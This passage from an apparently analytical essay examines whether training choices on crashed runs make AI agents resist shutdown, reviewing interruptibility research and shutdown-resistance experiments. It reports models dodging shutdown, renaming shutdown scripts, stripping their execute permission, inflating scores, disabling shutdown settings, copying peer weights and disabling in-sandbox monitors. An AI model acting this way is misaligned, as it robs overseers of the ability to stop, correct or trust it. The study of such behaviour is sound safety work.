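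The experiment used a grid where a supervisor may stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disables its off switch. After 100 million training steps, ordinary Sarsa and an evolution strategy, which searches directly for policies with high total reward, had learned to disable the switch. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa had not. The experiment did not include policy gradients, but GRPO with crashes scored as 0 also optimizes average total reward, so the evolution strategy is probably the closest comparison.

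Two other approaches resemble ways that trainers already handle crashed runs. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, roughly summarises the first as updating after an interruption as if the agent had received exactly the reward it expected. With a critic, this means continuing from the critic's estimate. Without one, the trainer could give each crashed run the mean reward of the valid runs. In the earlier group of three passes, three failures and two crashes, each crash would then receive 0.5, and every advantage would be the same as under dropping. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a related aim, effective disbelief, in which an agent behaves as though a particular event could never happen. Dropping random crashes has roughly that effect.

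A newer method directly rewards indifference to how long a run lasts. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in small grids to do well in whatever time they have without preferring longer or shorter runs. Thorstad objects that this sacrifices too much performance, because a longer run is often worth having. With the two routes above, a fully neutral agent would choose each route half of the time and succeed in 72.5% of runs on a reliable machine, compared with 80% for an agent that always took the long one. Dropping crashed runs avoids this loss of performance, but it doesn't train neutrality.

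### Experiments on shutdown

Premise 4 concerns what agents do when someone deliberately shuts them down, and several teams have tested this on finished models. In the best-known experiment, by Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, fetching each one with a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would run a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later questions. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88–95% of attempts.

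Instructions changed these rates greatly. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in 2% of attempts, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* reports a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 attempts per condition. Its measure was stricter, since an attempt counted as compliant only if the model immediately issued the command that triggered the shutdown.

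| What the model knew | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| A shutdown notice arrived during the task | 7% |
| The prompt had warned of a notice and asked for compliance | 84% |
| The prompt also gave shutdown priority and explained how to comply | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| The notice arrived only after the task was finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 attempts each. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, an independent replication, confirmed that clearer instructions removed the resistance in o4-mini.

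The 7% figure is less alarming than it looks, because much of the time Gemini instead submitted early, saved its results or read the scripts. Orseau and Armstrong had suggested that an agent with notice of a scheduled interruption should prepare for it so that little work is lost, as saving results does. In some attempts in the second condition, Gemini went further and tried to rename the shutdown script or remove its permission to run.

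Other experiments test whether a model will protect another model. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) reports that all eight models tested did so, by inflating scores, disabling shutdown settings or copying the other model's weights, at rates of up to 99%. A later replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, found effects in the same direction for five of these models in most scenarios. It also found that four models protected a human colleague from dismissal about as readily as they protected another AI from shutdown. An agent that had only learned to keep its own sandbox running would have no obvious reason to protect another AI or a human colleague.

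The replication also followed one small model, OLMo-3-7B, through its later training. Its rate of misconduct, summed over four kinds, was 16.3 after supervised fine-tuning, 17.5 after preference training and 15.1 in the final model. Most of the behaviour was therefore present after supervised fine-tuning, when the model had only imitated examples, although those examples may have come from models trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers caution that they tested a single model family and did not investigate causes.

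None of these experiments links shutdown resistance to how developers handle failed training runs. Doing so would have been difficult because most of the tested models' developers have not disclosed how they handle them. A direct test would train several copies of one model in sandboxes where a protective action is available, scoring crashed runs as 0 for some copies and discarding them for others. A third set, trained without crashes, would show how much resistance comes from the rest of training. All the copies would then take a shutdown test like Palisade's.

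### Other explanations for resistance

The simplest explanation for the maths experiments is that the models were trying to finish the task. Google DeepMind's team found that whenever Gemini failed to comply in the second condition, its written reasoning mentioned completing the task or keeping its progress. Compliance after the task was finished also fits this explanation.

That control is good evidence against survival as a goal in itself, but it does not rule out an effect of crashes in training. After an agent submits its work, the trainer shuts down the sandbox and the agent loses nothing. Training that scored crashes as 0 would therefore teach the agent to protect unfinished work and to accept shutdown once the work is submitted, which is what the models did. A general drive to finish tasks would produce the same behavior, so the control cannot distinguish that drive from a habit learned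 on crashed runs.

Ambiguous instructions also explain part of the behaviour. The user had asked for answers to the problems and the shutdown notice interfered with that task, so it was unclear which should take priority. Gemini sometimes treated the notice as part of the puzzle. In the second condition, this possibility appeared in its reasoning in 89% of the attempts where it did not comply immediately.

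A commenter on DeepMind's post argued that clear instructions may outweigh the reasoning that leads to resistance without removing it, and expected such reasoning to grow stronger with more training on long tasks. One of the post's researchers answered that the results can be explained entirely by the model following instructions and noticing that a shutdown would prevent this particular task. If the commenter is right, discarding crashed runs would not prevent resistance to shutdown, because an agent rewarded for completing tasks can learn to remove obstacles in runs that never crash and then treat a shutdown as another obstacle.

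Models may also repeat ideas about survival from text they were trained on. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on short answers that argue for their continued operation, for example because a shutdown would lose context and unfinished work. The training examples had a single turn, but the models also argued for their survival in audits of up to eight turns covering 36 scenarios. This shows that imitation can be enough to produce the behaviour, though the researchers chose the text for that purpose. For peer-preservation, *I'm Sorry HAL, I Can't Say That* (2026), a post on a Duke University site, raises the possibility that models overextend their safety training and treat deleting another model as harm.

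Reinforcement learning may contribute to shutdown avoidance even when no runs crash. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that models with more training on human feedback more often stated a preference for avoiding shutdown. That kind of training is usually based on ratings of written answers, so there is no sandbox that could fail. The 2026 paper also cautions that a model choosing to keep running in a test does not show that it is motivated by self-preservation.

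Premise 4 depends on which features of a crash an agent learns to respond to. A crash and a shutdown both end the run, but only a shutdown comes with a request. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which prefers to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when he asks. An agent could likewise work to prevent accidental crashes and still stop on request. Thorstad argues that current models generalise from features of this kind, and the effect of clear instructions in the maths experiments supports him. An agent trained with very few shutdown requests might still treat a bare shutdown notice, with no reason given, as another fault to work around.

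### What a trainer should do with a stopped run

Developers who discard interrupted runs have a good reason. If an operator stops a healthy run to free a machine, scoring it 0 teaches the agent only that the interruption was bad. Discarding the run avoids teaching that, with almost no downside, even if premise 4 turns out to be true.

Discarding every run that loses its sandbox is harder to defend, because an agent that carelessly fills the disk or kills the process that relays its commands would get no correction. Langlois and Everitt found the same trade-off in a second grid, where the agent could drink whisky for a small reward and afterwards often moved at random. Agents trained with the two methods that ignored outside interference left the off switch alone, but they also drank the whisky, because those methods ignored damage the agents did to themselves. Agents trained with two other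 methods avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

They note that one algorithm can handle both outside interference and events that are part of the environment, if the designer decides case by case which is which. For a coding agent, that means discarding runs stopped by operators or machine faults and scoring crashes the agent causes as 0. The AppWorld rule of Pu and colleagues comes close to this, but it is still difficult to tell whether the agent caused a crash.

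When an operator stops a run because the agent is doing harm, discarding the run leaves the harmful behaviour uncorrected, while penalising the stop itself gives the agent a reason to avoid the operator. The trainer could instead penalise any harmful actions it finds in the logs, including those from runs that nobody stopped, so that avoiding the operator would not by itself let the agent escape the penalty.

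Even when the trainer correctly attributes a failure to the agent, scoring it 0 can teach the agent to disable the monitor that stopped the run. Suppose the agent uses too much memory, a monitor inside the sandbox ends the run, and the trainer scores it 0. The agent can avoid that zero by using less memory or by disabling the monitor, and the reward is the same for both. If the monitor runs outside the sandbox, where the agent's commands can't reach it, the agent can avoid the zero only by using less memory. This weakens premise 3 and lets the trainer keep penalizing careless use of memory.
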